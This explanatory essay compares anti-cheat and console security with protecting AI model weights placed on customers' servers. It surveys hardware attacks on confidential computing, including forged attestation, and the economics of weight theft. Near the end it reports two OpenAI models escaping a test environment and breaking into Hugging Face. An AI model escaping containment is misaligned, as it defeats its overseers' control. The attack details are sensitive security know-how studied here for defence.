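The decoys may not work on a different vision model. Wang and colleagues designed them using a small model, and the decoys worked on a larger one from the same family in only 58.8% of views. AimTrap changes the textures from match to match and deletes them from memory afterwards, so cheat developers can't easily collect them. But developers could record the decoys from the screen with a capture card and train a model to ignore them.

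### Running the game somewhere else

Cloud gaming goes further than withholding positions, because the whole game runs in a data centre, much as an AI company can keep a model on its own servers. The player's device receives a video stream and sends back input. It holds no game memory to read, so wallhacks that depend on hidden positions stop working, whether they use a driver, a hypervisor or an expansion card. Wang and colleagues point out that screen-reading aimbots still work, because the player has to see the picture.

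Delay is a serious drawback in a shooter. On a gaming PC, the view turns as soon as the player moves the mouse, without waiting for the server. With cloud gaming, the movement has to reach the data centre, which then draws, compresses and sends back a new picture. If the network round trip takes 30 milliseconds and compressing and decompressing the video takes another 15, the view turns 45 milliseconds later than on a PC, which is almost three frames at 60 frames a second.

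The company also has to provide the computers that players now buy for themselves. Wang and colleagues cite an average of 902,000 people playing Counter-Strike 2 at any time over two years, with a peak of 1.8 million. If running the game in the cloud cost 20 cents per player per hour, an invented price, serving the average number of players would cost about $1.6 billion a year. The company would need about twice that capacity to handle the peak, and much of it would be idle when fewer people were playing.

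## Consoles and confidential computing: security hardware in its attacker's hands

A games console runs the game in the player's home, just as a PC does, but its maker designs the hardware and can build it to resist attacks by the player. Microsoft did this with the Xbox One, released in 2013. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) traces the motive to piracy, which could ruin console makers because they sell the machine for less than it costs to produce and earn the money back on games.

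### The Xbox One's one trusted chip

Tony Chen, one of the Microsoft engineers behind the console's security, had to plan for an attacker who owns the machine and can connect equipment to any wire in it. Chen explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that the console therefore cannot trust any data it reads from flash memory, the hard drive or even main memory. According to 3mdeb, that left the processor chip as the only trusted part. Its circuits are so fine that altering them would cost far more than a pirate could save.

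The chip contains a small security processor that starts before everything else. Its first program is in a boot ROM, a memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. As with Secure Boot, each program checks the next one's signature. Each stage can use only the keys it needs. The most important key is available only while the boot ROM is running, so someone who later takes over the operating system won't find it.

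The processor decrypts a game inside the chip and re-encrypts it with a different key before writing it to main memory, so a player who connects a probe to the memory gets only encrypted data.

Microsoft also dealt with old software that has known flaws, a major problem with Windows drivers. The chip contains fuses that Microsoft can blow but nobody can restore, and the console uses them to reject withdrawn versions. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) adds that the keys change between versions, so breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The boot ROM is the exception, because Microsoft can't replace it.

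3mdeb reports that Microsoft wanted a modification to cost more than ten games, or about $600. In the buyer's sum from the first section, that cost sets a minimum for *p*, the price of the cheat. Chen did not aim to stop every attacker, and someone with a chip maker's laboratory could still get through. 3mdeb says Chen described a group that bought several consoles and scraped the chips away layer by layer to find where to drill. But in Chen's own summary, nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating in almost six years, so the group had evidently not turned its work into a product.

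### Broken after twelve years

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to break the boot ROM of the original Xbox One. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls this the first successful attack at that level, about 12 years after the console's release. The attack, known as Bliss, uses glitches, very short drops in the chip's supply voltage that make the processor skip or garble an instruction. One glitch keeps the boot ROM from turning on its memory protection. A second makes the processor run the attacker's instructions.

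Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one of every 10,000 attempts. At a hypothetical one attempt per second, that would be one success in just under three hours. Finding the right moments to glitch took far more work. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time to make such attacks harder, and the console gives hardly any outward sign of what the security processor is doing. Gaasedelen had to develop his own tools to observe it, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering reports that the tuning took millions of runs.

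The attack takes control before the console checks any signatures. The attacker can then decrypt every stage of the firmware and run his own software at every level. Microsoft can't repair the flaw because it is in the silicon. The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) says the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and X. Microsoft had added protection against glitches to the One X, according to Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018).

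The design did very well by Chen's economic standard. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes the attack as impractical for widespread use, and a player running pirated games would presumably have to repeat the glitches at every startup.

Weak demand may also have helped the console last twelve years without its security being broken. One commenter on Hacker News suggests that few people cared enough to attack it, because they could go elsewhere. Another points out that its official developer mode let owners install their own software, which removed a common reason for hacking consoles.

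Keeping the firmware secret is harder than preventing piracy, because one successful attack on one console is enough to decrypt the firmware for everyone.

### Keeping a server's owner out

Cloud customers face a similar problem, because the company that rents them a server also controls it. Confidential computing is a set of processor features meant to stop this company from reading a customer's data while the server is working on it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technique as separating the cloud provider, which runs the chip, from the processor maker, which secures it, and from the customer, who controls the data.

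Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. In all three, the processor decrypts the data only inside the chip and encrypts whatever it writes to main memory. A hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine or take memory away from it, but any page it reads is encrypted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA has extended this kind of protection to its graphics processors, which do much of the computing for large language models.

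The customer also needs a signed report, like a TPM's, showing that the processor is genuine and is running the right program. On Intel servers, each processor has its own key, which Intel certifies. An Intel enclave uses that key to certify a second key, which signs the reports.

Anyone who copies the first key can use it to certify a second key of their own, then sign any report with the second key. The report will look genuine even if it comes from a computer with no protection.

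### One value, encrypted twice

Suppose a program stores 0 at a memory address, replaces it with 1, and later stores 0 there again. The table shows what a probe on the wires between processor and memory might pick up under two kinds of encryption. The encrypted numbers are invented.

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a write counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 83 | 83 |
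| Second | 1 | 17 | 46 |
| Third | 0 | 83 | 29 |

Deterministic encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same result. An observer without the key who sees 83, 17 and 83 at one address knows that the first and third values are equal. If he finds out once that 83 means 0, he can recognise every later 0 at that address. By collecting such pairs, he can compile a dictionary, which works best when the value has few possibilities. He needs a separate dictionary for each address because the encryption depends on the address.

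An attacker who can also write to the memory can replay old data. Suppose the value records whether a licence has expired, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The attacker copies the ciphertext, 83, while the licence is valid and writes it back after the program has stored the 1. The processor decrypts 83 to 0, so the program treats the licence as valid again.

The last column of the table includes a counter that goes up with every write. The two zeros now look different, so the observer learns nothing by comparing them. If he puts the first 83 back after the second write, it fails a freshness check because it doesn't match the newer count. But the processor has to store a counter for every small block of memory and check that nobody has turned the counters back, which uses memory and slows reads and writes.

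Intel's original SGX, for ordinary PCs, had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support 1 terabyte on servers, about 2,000 times as much. The change also removed protection against replay attacks.

Even the original SGX left memory addresses unencrypted. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded these addresses with a probe on the wires of an SGX machine. They obtained confidential data from a spell checker and from Memcached, a program that stores data in memory for quick access. Each word a spell checker looks up is in a different place in its dictionary, so the sequence of addresses can reveal the text.

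### From a $10 attack to forged attestation

Since 2024, researchers have published four inexpensive attacks on the memory of these servers. In the first, BadRAM, the attacker makes a memory module appear larger than it is, so that two different addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then use one address to reach data that the processor protects only at the other. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (*BadRAM*, 2025) used this attack against SEV-SNP with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek.

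AMD acknowledges in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* that an attacker could overwrite the memory of a protected virtual machine. It scored this as a loss of integrity with no loss of secrecy. That score is narrow, because someone who can change a running program may be able to make it reveal its data. The attack did not always require physical access, because software with kernel access could change the recorded size of a memory module on servers whose modules do not protect that record.

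Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX already checked for duplicate addresses when the machine started, according to *Rogue Memory*, a website about BadRAM. AMD responded with its own fix, but a check at start-up works only if the memory keeps behaving the same way afterwards.

Battering RAM, by much of the same team, exploits that assumption. A small circuit board between the processor and the memory module passes signals through normally until the check is over, then redirects addresses. The board cost less than €50 to build, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that the attack could compromise the secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines.

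Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack that reads memory traffic without altering it. They built a dictionary of encrypted values and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In TEE.fail, researchers at the same two universities extended the attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory, and to TDX and SEV-SNP, for a similar price.

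TEE.fail obtained Intel's certification key by observing a single signature. To sign something, the Intel enclave splits a secret number into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table of precomputed results. The observer can't decrypt the table but can see which encrypted entry matches the one the enclave has just used. Each match reveals a piece of the secret number, and the complete number is enough to calculate the key.

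The attacker also has to control the operating system, so that he can put the relevant data on the wires he is watching and pause the enclave at the right moments. The server's owner already has this control. The machines whose keys were extracted had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer checking them would have found nothing wrong.

AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent such comparisons. This stops only software attacks, because the encrypted data still travels along the wires between the processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a protected virtual machine.

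The table includes the processor generations listed in Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* (2024) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). All four attacks require physical access to the server, except when BadRAM is carried out through software.

| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | $10 | Power to overwrite protected memory | Check at start-up |
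| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD processors with SEV-SNP | under €50 | Access to protected memory | None from AMD; Intel offers an integrity mode on newer Xeons |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | None |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 | under $1,000 | Intel certification key, and keys inside protected programs | None |

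Intel's integrity mode helps against attacks that redirect or alter memory, but it can't stop WireTap or TEE.fail because they change nothing it could detect. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has ruled out an update to the memory encryption on current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The low prices matter as much as the results. TEE.fail's developers used second-hand equipment and say a hobbyist could do the same. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that can observe memory in this way. Companies relying on confidential computing had often argued that such attacks needed expensive tools and a well-controlled laboratory.

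### A borrowed report from NVIDIA

According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Chuang and colleagues showed a narrower result for NVIDIA. They took a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own, but did not read a graphics processor's protected memory or extract its attestation key.

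They tried this on software built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs under TDX. With the stolen Intel key, they could forge the report for the main processor, and they used the borrowed report for the graphics processor. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. A user who had checked both reports could have sent confidential questions to a machine whose operator could read them.

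The gap is similar to the one Garrett objected to in Epic's use of the TPM. In both cases, a genuine signature doesn't prove that the chip belongs to the computer doing the work. A stronger link between the two reports could prevent the borrowing, but it would have to still work if Intel's key were stolen.

No one has published an attack on the graphics processor itself, but this is only mildly reassuring because NVIDIA's system is, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, proprietary, highly complex and hard for researchers to inspect.

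### An attack that needs no probe

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. The attack uses a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run the attacker's code on its security processor. It then uses a second flaw, in the circuit that controls access to the chip's fuses, to read the secret seed from which AMD derives the chip's attestation keys.

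The key also depends on the firmware version, which should allow a customer to reject a processor with outdated firmware. But someone who has the seed can calculate the key for a newer version without installing it, then sign a report that describes a fully updated server. Replacing a compromised key with another from the same seed doesn't help.

This result suggests that a locked server room doesn't solve the problem. The attacker presumably needs extensive control over the server's software, but confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even from someone with that control.

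### The makers' answer

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the memory attacks work. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. It responded similarly to Battering RAM. But it had treated BadRAM as a vulnerability, probably because attackers could sometimes carry it out with software alone.

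Intel says that if an attacker has physical access, its server encryption gives only limited secrecy and no protection against tampering or replay. It published these limits in 2021 and does not plan to issue a vulnerability record for WireTap or Battering RAM. It says customers "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

That is an adequate answer for a hospital or a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings. Its main concerns are other customers on the same machine, a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, and an administrator who works remotely, none of whom can attach a probe to the memory. A technician in the building could, so the customer still depends on the provider to control its staff.

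The limits are easy to miss, however. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on BadRAM and Battering RAM, describes protection against physical threats, including eavesdropping on the memory wires, as a promise of confidential computing. A customer who has heard that promise may not check a technical paper for the exclusion.

The answer doesn't help someone whose attacker owns the server. Many blockchain projects are in this position because they accept any computer that presents a valid attestation report, wherever it is. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, uses TDX to stop the operators of its servers from exploiting users' transactions, which are worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

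A single break could do more damage to Secret, another blockchain project, which had a market value of $57 million. Secret kept the contents of its contracts private with one master key, which every participating server stored in an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. One dishonest operator could therefore have exposed the whole network's confidential data, even if every other operator followed the rules.

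Several of these projects have since begun to check where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. A stricter method is to list the individual processors known to be in secure buildings and withhold secrets from all others. Intel similarly suggests that a cloud provider identify the certificates of the processors it controls. A forged report signed with a key from a server in someone's garage would then fail, because that processor is not on the list.

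These checks can establish that a company the customer already trusts holds the server, but they cannot make it safe to send the secret to a server whose owner wants to copy it.

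## What the record implies for model weights on a customer's machine

AI companies have begun to send their customers such a secret in the form of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying its developer, train away its safeguards, or publish it.

### One copy is enough

Like the user of a wallhack, a weight thief only has to read memory, and weights are easier to find than a few bytes of player coordinates. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), explains that common AI software stores weights in large unbroken blocks, leaves them there and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. The thief has much more data to copy than the cheater, but he doesn't need it in real time. The 2017 expansion card, which copied 75 megabytes a second, would need just under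 two hours to copy a hypothetical model that took up 500 gigabytes of unencrypted memory.

In most other respects, too, the cheat seller has the harder job.

| | Cheat | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Successes needed | One in every match | One |
| Where it has to work | Thousands of ordinary PCs | One machine, in a laboratory if necessary |
| Effect of the next update | May break the cheat | None on the copy |
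| What the server can withhold | Opponents the player cannot see | Nothing, if the whole model runs on the customer's machine |
| Effect of a ban | The player loses the account | The thief loses updates and support but keeps the copy |

Anti-cheat works largely by making cheats unreliable. In late 2023, the average Valorant cheat worked only half the time, which is frustrating for subscribers who want to use it whenever they play. Unreliability does less to protect model weights, because a thief whose attack works on only one day in 30 still gets the model.

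### When cheating and theft stop paying

In the buyer's sum from the first section, a player is deterred when

*p* + *qL* > *v*.

Suppose a month of cheating is worth $80 to a player, the cheat costs $50, and he has a 20% chance of losing an account worth $60. (These amounts are invented.) His expected cost is $62, so he buys the cheat. If better anti-cheat raises the cheat's price to $70, his expected cost rises to $82 and he stops. Another player who values cheating at $150 keeps buying, but the game company can tolerate a few players like him.

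Theft of the weights does not pay when

*c* + *sF* > *w*.

Here *c* is the cost of extracting the weights, *s* the chance of being caught and punished, *F* the cost of the punishment, and *w* what the copy is worth to the attacker. A game company wants the first inequality to hold for most players. An AI developer needs the second to hold for everyone who can get hold of a machine, because the first successful thief can sell or publish the weights. The weights' safety therefore depends on the best-placed attacker. The amounts in this table are also invented.

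| Attacker | Worth of the copy (*w*) | Cost of extraction (*c*) | Expected punishment (*sF*) | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous buyer of a PC | $100,000 | $20,000 | 1% of $1 million = $10,000 | Yes, by $70,000 |
| Company with a contract | $20 million | $1 million | 30% of $200 million = $60 million | No, it loses $41 million |
| Hostile state's laboratory | $500 million | $10 million | 0 | Yes, by $490 million |

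Only the risk of punishment deters the company. If the chance of punishment were 5%, its total cost would fall to $11 million and the theft would be profitable. The state laboratory faces no threat of a lawsuit, so extraction alone would have to cost more than $500 million to deter it.

A hostile state could get at the weights without being a customer itself, by setting up a front company, bribing a technician or buying a diverted server. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the White House official Michael Kratsios has claimed that the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K3 used NVIDIA chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand. If smugglers can move advanced chips, they can presumably also move a server meant for an approved customer.

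The risk of theft also grows with the number of customers. If each of 200 sites independently had a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reducing the risk at each site to 0.1% would still leave a chance of about 18%. By contrast, a game with cheaters in only 1% of its matches is doing well. The sites would not really be independent, because they use similar hardware and a single flaw could expose many of them at once.

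### RAND's levels of attacker

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded possible attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated how feasible each would be for each grade of attacker, and defined five levels of security. A developer that is safe from criminals may therefore still be at a low security level, because a state can use methods that criminals lack the resources for.

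When VentureBeat published *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI kept its most capable models on servers it controlled. It told VentureBeat that it gave outsiders access through an API, which accepts questions and returns answers, to protect the weights. A developer that installs a model on a customer's premises gives up this separation between users and weights, and the customer and its staff become possible attackers.

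A later RAND report extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make a model work. It lists 44 ways to attack them and describes them as harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely within a company. Stealing the weights could also expose some of these ideas, since the thief needs the model's structure to run it.

### Models on a consumer's PC

Anonymous buyers are a serious problem for any developer that ships valuable weights to consumers. The developer can't inspect a buyer's PC and may not know the buyer's name, and it takes only one skilled hobbyist among a million customers to extract the weights. Hardware limits the potential loss, because a model that runs on an ordinary PC has to be much smaller than one that needs a server with eight GPUs.

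*MirageNet* (2026) proposes a way to protect models on users' own devices. A secure enclave has too little memory and computing power for a whole model, so most of the weights stay outside it in encrypted or disguised form, while the enclave stores the keys. A weaker version of the scheme disguises only some of the weights, and the attacker has to work out which ones. The attacker doesn't need to recover every weight exactly, because a copy that behaves the same way is good enough.

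The proposal assumes that an attacker can see everything outside the enclave and nothing inside it. The second part looks optimistic given the attacks on server enclaves, although those were on different hardware. The proposal's stated aim is to prevent cheap extraction, much as an anti-cheat tries to make cheats expensive. That may be enough for a model that cost little to train, but one determined attacker could still extract the weights and publish them for everyone.

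### Frontier models in the server room

In April 2025, Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, names NVIDIA as its partner. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the release included Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes two versions of the product. One is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The other stays connected to Google and runs on the customer's own hardware.

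For one connected service, Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies a Dell server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors, 2 terabytes of memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The customer buys and maintains the server, and Google manages the software (Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*). Before installation, the customer must give Google the server's identification details. A Google technician then visits to set up the software.

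Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines on this server, and Google checks them by remote attestation over a constant internet connection. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. A game server similarly removes a player whose anti-cheat stops reporting. Google can cut off a customer whose machine fails the check, but it cannot recover a copy of the weights the customer has already made. A probe that only reads signals on the memory wires need not interrupt the connection.

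The air-gapped version can't send Google regular reports, so its protection depends more on the machine itself. Cirrascale, which supplies servers with Gemini installed, began offering an air-gapped version in April 2026. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. He also said that if someone violates the rules of confidential computing, the server shuts down and records a marker, and the customer has to return it to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

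Losing the model at shutdown protects it from a thief who steals the disks or an unplugged server, but not from one who reads the memory while the server is running, as a wallhack does with a game. VentureBeat's article cites no independent test of the appliance and does not explain how a disconnected server gets the model back after a power cut.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took a different approach in December 2026, when it began offering Anthropic's Claude models in customers' data centres through AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way. The customer provides the building and electricity, while AWS installs and operates the equipment, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Most of the customer's staff should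 therefore have no administrative control over the servers in their building.

GIGAZINE's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026) describes a diagram of the system that Anthropic published. Claude and its automatic safety checks run on the customer's site, while AWS manages and updates the software from one of its own regions. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable available in some regions.

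AWS says a hardware system called Nitro v7 gives "Zero Operator Access" to the chips. This is mainly a promise to customers that neither AWS nor Anthropic can read their data. It may also protect the weights, because a system that blocks every operator should also block the customer's administrators. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments.

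Amazon says AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set, but an outsider would need to know those requirements to judge how well the weights are protected. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* calls Zero Operator Access a design claim and advises customers to ask how AWS audits it.

### What the encryption covers

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that confidential virtual machines and Intel's attestation protect the model weights and the customer's prompts while in use. Dell says that the model and the data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. The GPU still has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so their safety at that point depends on how well the GPU protects its memory and circuits.

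The Intel processor in Google's specification is a fifth-generation Xeon, one of the generations affected by TEE.fail. A model's owner usually sends the decryption key for the weights only after the customer's machine passes attestation. A customer who had extracted the certification key from their own processor could forge the attestation report and request the decryption key from an unprotected machine. Registering servers in advance would keep out strangers, but not a registered customer whose processor the owner already knows.

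This route is possible, but it has not been demonstrated against Gemini. Google may have other checks, and the attacker would also need an acceptable report for the GPUs. The memory attacks in the last section recovered keys and other protected data, but not the weights of a commercial model. They still show that a valid Intel report does not prove that the customer cannot read the memory.

Attestation also covers only part of a model's lifecycle. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic considers only how to protect a model while it answers questions, and gives insecure backups of the weights as an example of a danger outside the paper's scope.

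*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance. It warns that a system running a model in an enclave must also encrypt questions and answers in transit, protect the weights in GPU memory, isolate the computation from the rest of the server and restrict outgoing connections, through which a copy of the weights could leave.

CloakLM splits the weights into pieces and rearranges them in GPU memory, so a thief who copies the raw memory also has to put the pieces back in order. The thief has to do this only once and can work on the copied data for months. CloakLM also depends on the GPU's drivers and firmware being trustworthy, so it is more useful against other tenants of a shared data centre than against an owner who can replace that software.

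Developers could also tie the weights to particular hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a fingerprint, so the weights produce correct results only on the matching chip. A copy of the file is then useless unless the thief also reproduces what the chip does.

The most extreme version builds the weights into the chip's circuits. Taalas makes such chips, and the paper says they produce about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second per user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. This design leaves no file to copy and no memory traffic carrying the weights, but the customer still has the chip, and a laboratory that can take it apart layer by layer might be able to read the weights from the circuits. The cost could be high enough to stop a company, though perhaps not a state. The developer also has to make a new chip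 for every new model.

### The case for trusting a business customer

Companies that install their models on customers' premises have good arguments for doing so. Unlike an anonymous cheater, a bank has a name and address that the developer knows. The developer can put inspections and penalties in the contract, and can sue the bank in a court that will enforce the judgment. A bank caught stealing weights could also lose its licence or its own customers. In the condition above, *F* is very large, so even a moderate chance of discovery should deter the bank's management from stealing the weights.

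A customer's employees may have different incentives from the customer itself. In January 2024, a model belonging to the French AI company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaker didn't need to attack the hardware, because Mistral had given the customer the weights. Mistral had also watermarked the copy, but tracing a leak doesn't remove the file from other people's computers. Confidential computing would be an improvement in a case like this, because most employees lack the skill or equipment to attack a processor.

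A tamper-responding enclosure can make physical attacks harder by surrounding the circuits with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and erasing the keys if someone cuts through. This suits a small security chip better than a whole AI server. The server Google specifies has six 2,800-watt power supplies, so an enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving room for a probe. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts without accidentally erasing the keys. In describing the Cirrascale server, Driggers does not say whether it has such sensors or relies on the processor to detect a violation, and the processor cannot detect a probe that changes nothing.

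A model also loses commercial value as better ones appear, so its protection doesn't have to last forever. Suppose a copy is worth $100 million today, its value halves every six months, and stealing it would cost $30 million in total. If extraction takes a year, the copy is worth only $25 million by the end and the theft no longer pays. The break-even delay is

6 × log₂(100 ÷ 30) ≈ 10.4 months.

The Xbox One's boot ROM resisted attack for about 12 years, but its attackers had much less to gain than people trying to steal model weights would. A developer can reduce how long the protection needs to last by offering customers an older model. Google's documentation for the connected service lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already available on customers' premises in August 2025. Amazon, by contrast, advertises Claude's most intelligent models.

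Free alternatives also lower the value of a stolen model. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open-source models on its own air-gapped servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. A company that can do this benefits from stealing a model only to the extent that the model is better than the best free one.

These arguments are strong for a model whose theft would mainly cost its developer money, but weaker for one that could do serious harm without its safeguards. A model that can help someone attack computer networks doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears, although defenders may have fixed some of the flaws it could exploit by then. A hostile state may want the model for that reason, and it has no contract with the developer that it would lose by stealing it.

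### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

If the model stays on the developer's servers, the weights are never on a machine the customer controls. *SpliTEE* (2026), a system for protecting users' questions, assumes this arrangement. The user receives only the model's final output, so it is easy to keep the weights from them. Cloud gaming uses the same remedy, but it suits AI better because a short delay matters less to someone waiting for a written answer than to someone aiming a gun in a game.

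An intruder or a dishonest employee can still steal the weights. Developers often rent space in other companies' data centres, and CloakLM points out that they then give up physical control of the hardware. But a few large, guarded data centres are easier to inspect than hundreds of customers' server rooms, and data centre operators have less reason than customers to steal the model.

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching the weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. SpliTEE does not address attacks through queries. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kratsios called Chinese companies' distillation of American models "stealing". Transformer notes that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

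Distillation costs less if a model's answers reveal its reasoning. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security firm Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI service that let researchers move reasoning traces, which are records of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another.

Unlike weight theft, distillation requires continued access, so bans become useful again. Suppose distillation takes ten million answers and each account can request 10,000 a day. An attacker with 100 accounts needs ten days, during which the developer can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Each closure slows him down or forces him to get another account. He also has to pay for training, and the resulting model may fall well short of the original, whereas stolen weights are an exact copy.

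A developer loses much of this oversight when it moves the model to a customer's premises. Amazon says model providers have no access to customers' content in an AI Factory. The local safety checks could look for distillation, but if Amazon keeps that promise, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations those checks flag.

Customers want that privacy. Tom's Hardware reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has been able to retain data from customers who use Fable, which Anthropic says it does to detect misuse. Some companies worry about their business secrets, and a large American utility cancelled a planned test after Anthropic refused to give a permanent guarantee that it would keep no data. As with anti-cheat software, honest customers have to accept monitoring because a few others may cheat, although a business customer such as a bank has more bargaining power than a player.

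### AI and the price of expertise

Scarce skill has deterred attackers as much as expensive equipment has. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment but required a team of specialists. If AI systems can do part of the specialists' work, *c* falls even though the hardware stays the same.

Suppose an extraction takes two years of expert work at $300,000 a year and a $1,000 probe, for a total of $601,000. If AI did nine-tenths of the work at negligible cost, the total would fall to $61,000, and many more people could afford to try. The probe's share of the total would rise from about 0.2% to about 1.6%.

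AI appears able to do some of this work. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment through a software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already warned that such systems could find holes in corporate networks faster than defenders fix them. The incident involved networks and ordinary software, so it does not show that a model can defeat an anti-cheat, find a flaw in a motherboard's firmware or read a server's encrypted memory. A person also still has to attach the probe and keep a delicate machine running.

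Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos, a model focused on cybersecurity, so they could find their own weaknesses before attackers did. A game company could use such a model to check its driver before release, and Microsoft could use one to search for vulnerable signed drivers. If cheat developers still find a flaw, the company can patch it, and cheats become expensive again until someone finds another flaw.

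The timing of a flaw's discovery matters more for weights on a customer's machine. A chip maker can remove a flaw it finds before production, and a developer can fix its software before installing the model. But a server with flawed memory encryption may stay in the customer's building for years while the AI available to an attacker improves. A developer that relies on the high cost of extraction therefore has to estimate that cost for as long as the machine will hold valuable weights, taking into account the tools an attacker may have in the last year.
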